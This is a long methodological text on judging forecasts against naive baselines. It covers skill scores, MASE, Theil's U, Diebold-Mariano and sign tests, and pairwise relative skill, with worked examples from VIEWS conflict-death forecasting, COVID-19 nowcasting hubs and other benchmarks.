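The competition ended with a closing event for the teams in 2025, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders. The report refers readers to a public leaderboard for the results. Hegre and colleagues had planned a second article with a full evaluation. Mittermaier and colleagues report in a March 2026 revision of their paper that their models finished first among all grid-level entries in the live period. But the benchmarks were not entries, so this ranking does not show whether the trees overtook the twelve-month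 history, which had been ahead of them in February 2025.

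## Skill scores and what they hide

From an average CRPS of 49.36 alone, nobody can judge whether the recent-history distribution forecast deaths well in the VIEWS test years. Forecasters therefore often report a skill score, which compares a forecast's average error with a baseline's:

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast ÷ average error of the baseline).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, or 100%, and one that ties with the baseline has a skill of zero. A skill of 20% means the forecast's average error was a fifth lower than the baseline's, and a negative skill means the baseline was more accurate. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, value these percentages because they are easy to interpret. An organisation might adopt a new method for a 10% gain over a simple one, but not for a 1% gain.

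The formula only works with a score that is positive on average, so Pohle and colleagues rule out the log score. For a continuous quantity such as rainfall, the log score can be negative and depends on the units. If a forecaster switches from millimetres to metres, every log score falls by the same amount, which changes the ratio of two scores even though the forecasts are the same.

### What each ratio divides by

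Two other common measures also divide a forecast's error by that of a naive baseline.

| Measure | Error of the forecast | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Skill score (one minus the ratio) | Any suitable score, in the test period | The same score for a chosen baseline, in the test period |
| Theil's U | Root mean squared error, in the test period | Root mean squared error of persistence, in the test period |
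| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | Mean absolute error, in the test period | Mean absolute error of one-step persistence, in the training data |

The economist Henri Theil proposed more than one version of Theil's U; the table gives the usual one. A value below 1 means that the forecast beat persistence. The skill score for mean squared error is 1 − U², so the same result looks smaller if the evaluator takes the square root of the error. In the first VIEWS competition, the ensemble's 30% gain over the no-change forecast in mean squared error corresponds to a U of 0.84, a gain of only 16% in root mean squared error.

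The MASE, introduced by Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler in 2006, divides a forecast's average absolute error by the average size of the change from one period to the next in the training data. In a short test, persistence may make no errors, and dividing by its test error would then be impossible. A zero denominator is less likely with the training data because they usually cover more periods. But a MASE below 1 does not mean that the forecast beat persistence in the test period.

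In the earlier example, a country's monthly deaths rose unevenly from 150 to 400 over a year, and the average change from month to month was about 83 deaths. The war then settles into a steadier phase, and a model and persistence both forecast the next three months.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Average error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 410 | 380 | 430 | | |
| Persistence | 400 | 400 | 400 | 20 | 0.24 |
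| Model | 360 | 350 | 390 | 40 | 0.48 |

The model's MASE is 0.48, well below 1, but its error is twice that of persistence, so its skill score is −100%. The low MASE means only that the model's errors were smaller than the previous year's swings.

The opposite can happen when a war escalates. If 900, 1,000 and 1,100 people die in those three months, persistence misses by 600 on average. A model that predicts 700 each month misses by only 300, but its MASE is 3.6. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate this problem with a series that changes abruptly at the forecast origin. The social scientists' scores had the same flaw because they were relative to a random walk's errors in calmer years.

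The usual MASE also penalizes long-horizon forecasts because it divides their errors by one-step-ahead errors. On a random walk, the typical change over 14 months is about 3.7 (√14) times the typical change over one month. Persistence would therefore have an expected MASE of about 3.7 at that horizon, and a model with a MASE of 3 would have errors about 20% smaller than persistence. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend dividing by training errors at the same horizon, though they note that this is harder to calculate and explain.

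### How the baseline and the year set the result

Based on the scores that Hegre and colleagues published for the six VIEWS test years, the recent-history distribution has a skill of 69% against persistence, 13% against the all-zero forecast and 12% against the global sample. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in all three comparisons. The skill changes only because the baseline's score, which is the denominator, is 158.16, 56.84 and 56.17 respectively.

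Most of the 69% skill against persistence comes from 2023, when the persistence forecast repeated Ethiopia's wartime death toll. Without that year, that skill falls to 9%, while skill against the all-zero forecast rises slightly to 14%.

| Year | Skill against persistence | Skill against all-zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 28% | 40% |
| 2019 | 3% | 60% |
| 2020 | 10% | 33% |
| 2021 | 10% | 12% |
| 2022 | 5% | −3% |
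| 2023 | 93% | 6% |
| Average of the yearly skills | 25% | 25% |
| Skill from the six-year average scores | 69% | 13% |

The last two rows use the same yearly scores. Averaging the yearly skills makes persistence and the all-zero forecast appear equally hard to beat, but averaging the scores before dividing makes persistence appear far easier to beat. The second method gives more weight to years with large errors, while the first counts quiet and violent years equally. A report that gives only a percentage should at least specify which calculation produced it.

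Hegre and colleagues warn against comparing CRPS values from different test sets, because the values depend on how much violence there was. A skill score removes some of this dependence, but it also depends on how badly the baseline did. For example, the recent-history distribution's skill against persistence rose from 3% in 2019 to 93% in 2023, but it did not become thirty times better at forecasting.

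A high skill score against a weak baseline can also hide a narrow margin over a stronger one. The University of Turin's transformer has a skill of 69% against persistence too, but it barely beat the recent-history distribution.

### Ratios that explode

When a baseline makes almost no errors, small forecast errors can produce an extreme skill score. Suppose a country has had no deaths and one person dies there during the following year. Persistence predicts zero every month and has a total error of 1. A model that predicts half a death every month has a total error of 6, so its skill is −500%, although it never missed by more than half a death. If nobody dies, the baseline's error is zero and the skill score is undefined.

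The problem is worse when evaluators divide the errors period by period and then average the ratios. In an example from Hewamalage and colleagues, two forecasts have similar absolute errors of about 0.4, but one has an average ratio of 0.25 and the other 4.46. The gap arises because persistence does very badly on a series that zigzags from one period to the next. Summing the errors over many periods before dividing makes a zero denominator less likely, but one may still occur in a peaceful country.

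Some evaluators limit the ratio of a model's error to the baseline's. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for general forecasting models, treats any ratio above 100 as 100 and any below 0.01 as 0.01. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, the benchmark gives it the baseline's error. These rules keep the average finite, but a model that would have had five times the baseline's error on a task scores better if it crashes.

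Skill scores are also lopsided, because they cannot exceed 100% but have no lower limit. Halving the baseline's error gives a skill of 50%, and doubling it gives −100%, so a model that does each once has an average skill of −25%. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) reports negative scores so extreme that its colour charts cut off the lowest and highest 5%, though the original numbers still appear in the cells.

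*SpatialEpiBench* (2026) divides the errors of epidemic models by those of persistence. Across twelve datasets from the COVID-19 era, the average ratio was 1.159 (a skill of −16%) for models that used only each place's own history and 1.817 (−82%) for models that also used data from other places. On one dataset for influenza-like illness and one for RSV, a respiratory virus, both groups beat persistence by 13% to 27%. We cannot tell from the COVID-19 averages how often the models lost to persistence, because eleven ratios of 0.72 and one of 6 would also average 1.16.

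### How dividing can reward a dishonest forecast

A proper score may no longer be proper once it is divided by the baseline's error. Pohle and colleagues point out that skill scores rank forecasts in the same order as expected scores, and so give forecasters the right incentives. This is true if the evaluator averages the errors over a long test and divides once. It can fail if the evaluator divides month by month, because the baseline's error varies from month to month.

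In the earlier example, a country has a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 100. Suppose the baseline is a recent-history distribution in which one of the past twelve months had 100 deaths and the others had none. The baseline's CRPS is 0.69 if nobody dies and 84.0 if 100 people die. The table compares a forecast that gives the true probabilities with a flat forecast of zero.

| Forecast | Ratio if nobody dies | Ratio if 100 die | Expected skill, dividing each month | Skill from expected scores |
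|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 10% risk | 1.44 | 0.96 | −39% | 0.3% |
| Flat zero | 0 | 1.19 | 88% | −11% |

Dividing the forecast's error by the baseline's separately for each month reverses the ranking. In a quiet month the baseline's error is tiny, so the honest forecaster's small penalty for including the risk becomes a large ratio. In the month with 100 deaths, both the forecast and the baseline do badly, so the ratio stays close to 1. A forecaster who believes a disaster has a 10% chance does best under this rule by forecasting a chance of about 0.1%.

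A test of a single month creates the same incentive to understate the risk, even if the evaluator divides only once. As the test gets longer, any one outcome has less effect on the baseline's average error, and the incentive fades. In conflict data, it may fade slowly because a single month can dominate the average.

### Comparing forecasters who skip different weeks

Evaluators of epidemic forecasts often use pairwise relative skill when some teams don't submit forecasts for every week or place. For each pair of models, they keep only the forecasts that both made and divide one model's average score by the other's. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios, which with three models is the cube root of their product. They then divide this by the baseline's relative skill. Unlike with an ordinary skill score, lower is better, and a score of 1 means the model tied with the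 baseline.

Suppose an epidemic has ten quiet weeks and ten peak weeks. Persistence has an average error of 10 cases in the quiet weeks and 100 at the peak, or 55 overall. Model B has errors of 12 and 80, or 46 overall. Model A forecasts only the quiet weeks and has an average error of 9. Its average looks by far the best, but only because it excludes the peak weeks, when the other forecasts had large errors.

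The next table gives the pairwise ratios. Each model's comparison with itself counts as 1, so that the final result would equal the plain ratio of errors if no model had skipped any forecasts.

| Model | Ratio to A | Ratio to B | Ratio to persistence | Geometric mean | Divided by persistence's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.877 | 0.80 |
| B | 12/9 = 1.33 | 1 | 46/55 = 0.84 | 1.037 | 0.94 |
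| Persistence | 10/9 = 1.11 | 55/46 = 1.20 | 1 | 1.099 | 1.00 |

Model A no longer looks six times as accurate as persistence, but the scores are still misleading. A's error was 10% lower than persistence's in a direct comparison, but its final score corresponds to an error 20% lower. B's error was 16% lower, but its final score corresponds to 6%. A gained because the method also compared it with B in the quiet weeks, when B did badly. Without B, A would have scored 0.90. A model's pairwise score can therefore change when another team enters or leaves, even if the model's own forecasts stay the same.

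MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*. From October 2024 to June 2025, they evaluated five models that estimated what share of infections each variant of the COVID-19 virus caused in each US state. Laboratories take weeks to publish genetic sequences, so the teams had to estimate the recent past and the present (a "nowcast") as well as the next ten days.

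Two of the models, both from the California Department of Public Health, made forecasts only for California, and one of these began only at the end of March 2025. MacArthur and colleagues therefore compared the models using pairwise relative skill and analysed California separately. They scored the average estimates with the Brier score and the full distributions with the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once.

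Outside California, the best model scored 1.003 on the Brier score and 0.99 on the energy score, effectively tying the baseline. In California, the two local models scored 0.98 and 0.99 on the Brier score, perhaps because they had newer and more plentiful sequences. Results varied more between states. On the energy score, the model that tied nationally scored 0.79 in Colorado and 1.08 in New York.

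The baseline behind these numbers was a regression model that pooled sequences from the whole country and gave every state the same estimate, so the numbers don't show that the models failed to beat persistence. MacArthur and colleagues expected persistence to do poorly because recent sequences were scarce. As of 19 February 2025, California's most recent week with any data had a single sequence, so a persistence forecast based on that week would have given one variant a share of 100%. Against that forecast, the same models might have looked very skilful without being any more accurate.

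MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that scaled relative skill is not a proper score. They treat it as a practical tool for comparison and also report the energy and Brier scores. They caution that their results may not hold later, since the pooled baseline has done worse in more recent nowcasts.

### Two naive rules and one convention

Other evaluators use the same formula with different baselines. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, calculates pairwise relative skill but divides by the value for ARIMA, a family of models fitted to a series' past values. A relative skill of 0.9 in *EpiFlow* therefore means that a forecast improved on a fitted model, rather than on persistence as in many COVID-19 exercises.

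Two naive rules can have very different errors. Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026), in *IND-Eval*, collected 187 forecasting tasks from nine industrial sources, including oil wells, electricity meters and solar plants. They divided each model's error by that of seasonal repetition, which repeats, for example, the value from the same hour yesterday. Seasonal repetition therefore scores 1.000, while repeating the last value scores 1.217 on absolute error and 1.294 on the CRPS.

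The whole difference comes from four of the nine sources. In the other five, Haugland and colleagues found no fixed cycle that suited the data, so they set the season's length to one step, which makes seasonal repetition the same as persistence. For the electricity meters, where demand follows a daily cycle, persistence scores 2.05. If they had set the season to one step for all nine sources, persistence would have scored 1.000 on each, and every model would have looked better.

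Google's TimesFM-3, the best of the three models in the benchmark, scored 0.713 on absolute error. Its skill is 29% against seasonal repetition and 41% against the last value. On the electricity meters, its skill is 30% and 66%. Evaluators can convert between baselines by dividing one ratio by another, but only if both ratios come from the same test and are averaged the same way.

The test conditions can matter as much as the baseline. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts for simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks with a baseline that always repeats the last value. A simple linear regression had a skill of 49% when future conditions repeated an earlier event, but −7% when they went beyond anything in the past data. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 reached 72.5% over the whole benchmark. But the benchmark gives every model the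 future conditions, which persistence cannot use. Someone who forecasts next month's conflict deaths has no such information, so the 72.5% here is not comparable with the 69% on the VIEWS data, even though both scores use the same formula.

### Reporting the errors themselves

An evaluator who reports a skill score should also print the raw average errors of the forecast and at least two baselines, along with the test period. Readers need these errors to calculate skill against each baseline and can't recover them from the skill score alone.

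The two baselines should tend to fail at different times, because persistence fails when a war ends and the all-zero forecast fails when one continues. The recent-history distribution had more trouble beating persistence in 2019 and the all-zero forecast in 2023. A forecaster who reports skill against both cannot look good just because one baseline had a bad year. The recent-history distribution's skill against the better baseline each year ranged from −3% to 28%, well below 69%.

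## Telling a real gain from luck

In the VIEWS test years, the recent-history distribution beat persistence six times out of six, and the University of Turin's transformer beat the recent-history distribution twice. Either model's lower average error could come from a better method or from a few lucky months. To tell which, an evaluator has to estimate how often a forecast no better than its baseline would do as well by chance. That frequency depends on how many independent tests the data contain.

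### Many country-months, few tests

Six months of forecasts for 190 countries produce 1,140 errors. But about 165 of those countries have no conflict deaths in a typical month, so most of the difference between two forecasts comes from the other 25 or so. Their errors are also correlated, because wars last for months and spill over borders.

Even weak correlations between score differences matter when there are many of them. If n score differences each have variance V and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance (V/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With 1,140 differences and a correlation of only 0.05, the average is about as reliable as an average of 20 independent differences.

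A few wars also dominate the errors. Hegre and colleagues list the all-zero forecast's ten largest errors across the more than 13,000 country-months in the six test years. Nine were in Ethiopia or Ukraine, and the tenth was in Yemen in November 2021. A model's lead over a baseline may therefore depend on one or two wars.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Evaluators can avoid counting related countries as separate evidence by treating each month as one observation. The usual test comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. It allows many error measures, so evaluators can use it with the CRPS, and the forecast errors may be biased, skewed or correlated over time. It has four steps:

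1. For each month, average each forecast's errors over all countries, then subtract the model's average from that of persistence. The difference, d, is positive if the model did better.
2. Average d over the P months of the test.
3. Estimate the long-run variance of d as σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁), where γ₀ is the variance of d, γⱼ is the covariance between values j months apart, and h is the horizon in months.
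4. Calculate DM = √P × (average of d) / σ. If the two forecasts are equally accurate and the test is long, DM falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

The covariances are needed because the same unexpected event can cause errors in forecasts for nearby months. With a three-month horizon, a forecaster predicts May using data up to February and June using data up to March, so an unexpected ceasefire in April can cause errors in both. The sum stops at h − 1 because forecasts further apart than that have no unexpected events in common, at least if they use past data as well as possible.

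Suppose a model forecasts one month ahead, and its monthly leads over persistence for a year are 2, 1, −1, 3, 2, −2, 1, 40, 3, −1, 2 and −2 points of CRPS. The average lead is 4 and the standard deviation is about 11, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic (DM) is 1.26, which is weak evidence that the model beats persistence. Most of the lead comes from the eighth month. If that month's lead had been 3 instead of 40, the average would drop to 0.9 but DM would rise to 1.7. If it had been 4,000, DM would fall to 1.05. One huge win can never be strong evidence by itself, because it raises the standard deviation about as much as it raises the average.

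### Short tests and heavy tails

The test assumes that d has a stable mean and variance, that its values are less correlated the further apart the months are, and that there are enough months for its average to follow a normal distribution. All of these assumptions are doubtful for conflict data. A new war can change the typical size of d, and if extreme values are common enough, the variance is infinite and the threshold of 1.96 is not justified.

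Short tests cause false alarms even without extreme values. In *ForeComp*, Shin and Schor (2026) simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts and counted how often several versions of the test wrongly showed a difference, which should happen 5% of the time. The table gives results for forecasts 12 steps ahead.

| Periods in the test | Original test | Small-sample correction | Longer correlations, stricter threshold |
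|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35% | 13% | 8% |
| 75 | 16% | 11% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The small-sample correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold multiplies DM by the square root of [P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P]/P and uses a slightly higher threshold. With twelve monthly forecasts made six months ahead, it cuts DM by almost half. With six such forecasts, it reduces DM to zero, so the test cannot detect any difference in accuracy. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine learning with the Phillips curve from economics, applied the correction to samples of 204 to 208 observations, which it called modest. The live period of the second VIEWS competition covered twelve months.

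Tests on short samples also miss real differences. Shin and Schor simulated forecasts that differed in accuracy and adjusted each version of the test to give 5% false alarms. With 75 periods, no version detected the difference more than 13% of the time, while with 1,000 periods the best version detected it 81% of the time. A model that does not beat persistence by a statistically significant margin over a year may still be more accurate.

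The choice of test version can decide the result. Shin and Schor compared professional economists' forecasts of US growth in the current quarter with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original test gave a Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic of 2.79, apparently strong evidence for the economists, but the difference was not significant under any of the four more cautious versions. The economists' record from 1985 to 2007 was more convincing. Four quarters ahead, their root mean squared error was 26% lower than that of no change (p = 0.004), but only 2% lower than that of a simple model fitted to past growth (p = 0.71). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the forecasts were equally accurate. The economists' lead over no change was probably real, but a fitted model could match most of it.

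### Whole years as single tests

For the VIEWS test years, even months are too small a unit to treat as independent observations. The persistence baseline used the October 2022 count as its forecast for every month of 2023, so its twelve large errors were one error repeated. An evaluator can instead average d over each year and run an ordinary t-test on the six averages. Ibragimov and Müller proposed this method for blocks of time in general, and Shin and Schor include it. The table shows the results for the published yearly scores.

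| Comparison | Average lead (CRPS) | Years won | t | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history over persistence | 108.8 | 6 of 6 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| The same, without 2023 | 4.8 | 5 of 5 | 3.14 | 0.03 |
| Turin transformer over recent history | 0.46 | 2 of 6 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Decision trees over the best grid benchmark | 0.007 | 6 of 6 | 4.1 | 0.01 |

Dropping 2023 removes more than 95% of the recent-history distribution's lead but strengthens the evidence that the lead is real, because the other five leads are similar in size. The transformer's lead could easily be luck. The decision trees' lead on the grid is tiny but consistent, so it is unlikely to be luck. However, Mittermaier and colleagues designed the model when the outcomes for most of those years were already public.

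Block resampling uses the same yearly units without assuming a normal distribution. The evaluator draws six years at random from the six, allowing repeats, averages their leads, and does this thousands of times. Drawing whole years keeps each year's countries and months together, which preserves the correlations between them. For the recent-history distribution against persistence, 95% of the resampled averages would lie between about 3 and 320 points. About a third of the samples don't include 2023 and average below 9 points, while the rest average above 100.

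Every resampled average favours the recent-history distribution only because persistence didn't win any of the six years. Resampling cannot produce a kind of year that is missing from the data. Shorter blocks would give the evaluator more to draw from, but they would separate months that share a mistake and make the result look too certain.

### Counting wins

A sign test needs no variance estimate and can be done by hand. Suppose a model beats persistence in 8 of 12 months. If each were equally likely to win any month, all 2¹² = 4,096 sequences of wins and losses would be equally likely. The model wins exactly 8 months in 495 of them, 9 in 220, 10 in 66, 11 in 12, and all 12 in one. The one-sided p-value is therefore 794/4,096, or about 0.19, so a model with no advantage would do at least this well almost one time in five. Nine wins would give 0.07 and ten would give 0.02.

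The sign test counts wins regardless of their size, so one extreme month cannot decide the result. It still assumes independent months, and if wins come in runs, the true p-value is higher. It also shows which forecast wins more often, which may not be the one with the lower average error. In a country with a 10% chance of 100 deaths each month, a flat forecast of zero has a lower CRPS than the true distribution in nine months out of ten. A sign test over many months would strongly favour the forecast of zero, even though its expected CRPS is worse (10 against 9).

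For the recent-history distribution, six wins in six years give a one-sided p-value of 1/64, or 0.016. The sign test gives good evidence of an advantage where the t-test on all six years gave little, because the sign test is unaffected by how unusual 2023 was.

### One year's influence

A simple way to check the influence of any one year is to leave each out in turn and recalculate the averages.

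| Year left out | Persistence | All-zero | Recent history | Skill of recent history against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 158.2 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 69% |
| 2018 | 185.8 | 63.4 | 56.3 | 70% |
| 2019 | 187.9 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 69% |
| 2020 | 185.0 | 61.8 | 55.0 | 70% |
| 2021 | 172.7 | 50.7 | 43.9 | 75% |
| 2022 | 163.6 | 44.0 | 34.4 | 79% |
| 2023 | 54.0 | 57.5 | 49.2 | 9% |

Only leaving out 2023 changes the conclusions. Persistence then moves ahead of the all-zero forecast, and the recent-history distribution loses most of its advantage.

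One could treat 2023 as an outlier, because persistence's score that year probably reflects UCDP's late revision of Ethiopia's death toll. The other five years would then be a better guide to what a user should expect.

But excluding extreme years may remove the cases in which a better forecast would be most useful. Wars do end suddenly, and persistence will fail whenever a very violent one does. If modellers may drop any year that looks unusual, they can also drop years in which their own models failed.

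The first argument is stronger on the size of the 2023 gain, because the late revision made persistence look worse than it would have been at the time. That does not justify dropping extreme years in general. Six years are far too few to show how often a year like 2023 occurs. If one came once in 30 years and the rest resembled the other five, the recent-history distribution's skill against persistence would be about 34%. The evidence that it beats persistence is fairly good, but its long-run advantage could be anywhere from modest to very large.

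### Testing from many forecast origins

A single split into training and test data can also mislead because all the results come from one period. Hewamalage and colleagues contrast it with rolling-origin evaluation, in which the evaluator makes a forecast, moves the forecast date forward, adds the new data and forecasts again. This produces many test periods but also creates more chances for mistakes. Test data from one round become training data for the next, and a careless modeller may let a forecast use data from after the forecast date.

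The two methods gave different results for air pollution in Elche, in south-eastern Spain. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, used 2,350 daily measurements of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) from 2017 to 2024. They forecast one to seven days ahead with persistence, XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) and SARIMA (an ARIMA model with a seasonal cycle, here a weekly one).

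XGBoost, trained on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested on 325 days in 2023, had a skill of 23% to 30% against persistence at every horizon. Starting instead with data from 2017 to 2019 and moving the forecast origin forward one month at a time gave 47 monthly tests from 2020 to 2023. Across these tests, XGBoost's average skill was −19% one day ahead, −2% at three days, close to zero at two and four days, and only 7% to 14% at five to seven days. SARIMA's average skill was positive and higher than XGBoost's at every horizon, ranging from 3% one day ahead to 20% at six days.

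XGBoost's one-day-ahead forecasts failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months. García Crespi and colleagues did not test for significance, but a sign test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002 if the months were independent, so persistence's advantage at that horizon was probably not luck.

However, the change of method may not explain the whole reversal. The single split tested only 2023, while the monthly tests covered four years, and the early monthly tests had much less training data. García Crespi and colleagues also appear to have averaged monthly skill scores, which gives a calm month with a tiny persistence error as much weight as a month of dust storms. They could separate these effects by reporting the 2023 months alone and computing one skill score from the total errors. They reported no single-split result for SARIMA, so we can't tell whether it would also have beaten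 XGBoost there. The data come from one monitoring station, so XGBoost might do better elsewhere.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

Even a well-designed test overstates a model's advantage if the modeller ran many tests and reported the best. A model with no advantage has about a 2% chance of beating the baseline in at least 10 of 12 months. The second VIEWS competition had 24 entries. If 24 models had no advantage and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 37%. Real entries share data and methods, which lowers the chance, but trying several horizons and error measures raises it.

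One simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 24 models, the threshold becomes 0.2%, and a model would have to win all 12 months to pass a one-sided sign test. This is too strict when the models are similar. An evaluator can make this or any other correction only if the modeller reports how many versions they tried.

Modellers may not know the number themselves. Someone who tests a model, changes it and tests it again on the same years is gradually fitting it to those years, even if the training data never include them. Bodentien and Rüter, for example, openly tuned their model on the VIEWS test set. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015) argues that testing on held-back historical data is therefore not a good safeguard against over-fitting when comparing models, though it can show which model would have predicted the past better.

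### Forecasts made before the outcome

Modellers cannot tune a forecast to an outcome that has not happened yet. Hegre and colleagues compared their 2024 preprint to a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers commit to their methods before they see the results. The teams submitted their forecasts, and the organisers chose the main score, before the live period began. The best of the 24 entries may still owe part of its lead to luck, but readers know how many entries it was picked from.

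A backtest has an advantage over forecasts issued in advance because the modeller runs it after the outcomes are known. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a model called ShapeFinder with the VIEWS ensemble on four half-years in 2022 and 2023. The VIEWS forecasts were live. Each ShapeFinder forecast used only data from before its test period, but the model's designers made the forecasts later, when they could have seen which versions worked. The VIEWS model was also designed for horizons of up to 36 months rather than six. Even if ShapeFinder had won all four half-years, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06.

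In the live period of the VIEWS competition, nobody could tune a model to the outcomes, but every forecast started from April 2024, so the twelve months amount to little more than one test. The forecasts that VIEWS issues every month avoid both tuning to the outcomes and relying on a single starting point, provided that someone also saves the persistence forecast made from the data available at the time. Three years of them would give 36 starting points, but far fewer than 36 independent tests if one war dominated the period.

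## When a forecast wins in some countries and loses in others

A single war can determine the result of a comparison across countries, just as it can across months. Suppose that a model is compared with persistence at forecasting deaths in five countries. In one violent country, the model's average error is 220 deaths a month, against 200 for persistence. In each of four calmer countries, the model's error is 5 and persistence's is 10. Each forecast's errors add up to 240, so the model's overall skill is zero, although its error was half that of persistence in four of the five countries.

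| Summary | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Skill from total errors | 0% | How much the model reduces the total error across all five countries |
| Average ratio of the model's error to persistence's | 0.62 | The model's relative error in a country picked at random |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 0.59 | The factor by which the model typically changes the error |
| Share of countries won | 80% | How often the model is more accurate, by any margin |

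The model would halve the forecast error for the government of one of the calmer countries, but it would not help an agency that supplies hospitals in all five countries and whose costs rise with every death it fails to plan for.

The average ratio is as lopsided as the skill score. A model that halves the error in one country and doubles it in another looks 25% worse than persistence. The geometric mean avoids this because the two results cancel out, giving a ratio of 1.

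### Why results differ between countries

Skill scores can differ widely between countries simply because one month's count follows the last more closely in some countries than in others. In a stationary series where consecutive counts have correlation r, damped persistence has a squared-error skill of (1 − r)/2 against plain persistence. That is 5% in a country where r is 0.9 and 35% in one where r is 0.3, although damped persistence adds no insight in either. The table shows a model that appears to do better in the second country. V is the variance of the counts in each country.

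| | r = 0.9 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of persistence | 0.20V | 1.40V |
| Error of damped persistence | 0.19V | 0.91V |
| Error of the model | 0.16V | 0.98V |
| Model's skill against persistence | 20% | 30% |
| Model's skill against damped persistence | 16% | −8% |

In the second country, the model did worse than damped persistence, which pulls the last count towards the average. Evaluators who compare skill between countries should therefore include this baseline, estimating r separately for each country from data before the test.

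How much a model can improve on persistence also depends on the number of deaths. If deaths followed a Poisson distribution around a steady level, two consecutive monthly counts would typically differ by about 71% of that level in a country averaging 4 deaths a month, but only 7% in one averaging 400. Persistence carries this chance variation into its forecasts, so a model that averages several months gains more where counts are small. Actual conflict deaths vary far more than a Poisson distribution implies, even in large wars, so the gap between low-count and high-count countries is smaller than these figures suggest.

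Where all the counts are zero, persistence is always right, so a model can only tie or lose. Mittermaier and colleagues found how much this affects a tally of wins by country. They matched the VIEWS grid cells to 80 countries in Africa and the Middle East, then ranked their decision trees and five benchmarks by CRPS for each country in each test year, with 1 as the best rank.

| Forecast | Average rank, all countries | Average rank, countries with deaths that year |
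|---|---|---|
| All-zero | 2.08 | 3.24 |
| Last 12 months, cell and its neighbours | 2.32 | 2.83 |
| Last 12 months, cell only | 2.38 | 3.55 |
| Persistence | 2.60 | 4.24 |
| Decision trees | 3.70 | 2.43 |
| Global sample | 4.85 | 3.91 |

When the ranking included only countries with deaths, the trees rose from fifth place to first and persistence fell from fourth to last. Of the 80 countries, 32 had no deaths in any of the six years, and in any given year at least 39 had none. The trees always predict at least a small chance of violence, so in a peaceful country they lose narrowly to the all-zero forecast, and a ranking counts a narrow loss the same as a large one.

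Mittermaier and colleagues consider the countries with deaths the more relevant test, and for most users they are probably right. But selecting countries by outcome favours any forecast that leaves some chance of violence everywhere. Selecting countries that had deaths in the five years before the test would avoid this bias but leave out most new conflicts.

Reporting quality also differs between countries. Razakason and colleagues found that the latest count is less complete in some African countries than in others, so persistence starts from a worse number in those countries. Where authorities publish cases irregularly, an evaluator may be unable to tell a bad forecast from a bad count. For this reason, *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide* (Krymova, Béjar and colleagues, 2021) limits its main test to 80 countries with frequent reports and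 few outliers.

A country may also go through a regime change in the statistical sense, a lasting shift in how a series behaves, as when a war ends. Almost any model would have beaten persistence in Ethiopia in 2023, after the fighting in Tigray had stopped, but that result is a poor guide to whether persistence will lose there again.

### COVID-19 results by country

Krymova and colleagues' model was simple. It removed the weekly reporting cycle and the outliers from each country's daily cases, then extended the latest trend for seven days. Persistence assumed that the next week would bring as many cases as the last. The test began in April 2020 and seems to have ended in December 2021. (The paper gives December 2022, but it scored the forecasts against data from January 2022.)

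| Measure | Countries where the model beat persistence, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 72 |
| Median absolute error | 66 |
| Weighted interval score | 71 |
| Both mean absolute error and weighted interval score | 68 |
| Neither of these two | 5 |

In the United States, the model's mean absolute error was 25% lower than persistence's. The forecasts used only the data available on each date, which makes the comparison realistic. However, Krymova and colleagues put the method into production in September 2020, so they could have adjusted it to fit the first five months of the test.

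The paper reports that the countries where the model lost to persistence typically had long plateaus, or trends and weekly cycles that changed quickly. The model beat persistence when the trend was rising or falling by more than 3%. Its advantage may therefore depend more on the phase of the epidemic than on the country, since the same country can have a plateau in June and a wave in November. A forecaster could use the model when the trend is rising or falling by more than 3% and persistence otherwise, but would need to test that rule on later data, because the 3% threshold comes from the same test that showed the model's advantage.

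The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub offers a broader test because dozens of teams took part. It collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead. The organisers combined the forecasts into an ensemble and compared both the ensemble and the individual forecasts with a baseline that repeated the latest count, with a spread that widened at longer horizons. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* covers the year from March 2021.

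The ensemble's score was a median of 0.71 times that of the baseline, which repeats the latest count, across combinations of country, horizon and target (cases or deaths). In three-quarters of the combinations, the ratio was 0.88 or lower. The individual models had a median ratio of 1.04, so they did worse than the baseline in more than half of the combinations. The ensemble's median ratio across countries rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 at four weeks for cases, but only from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths.

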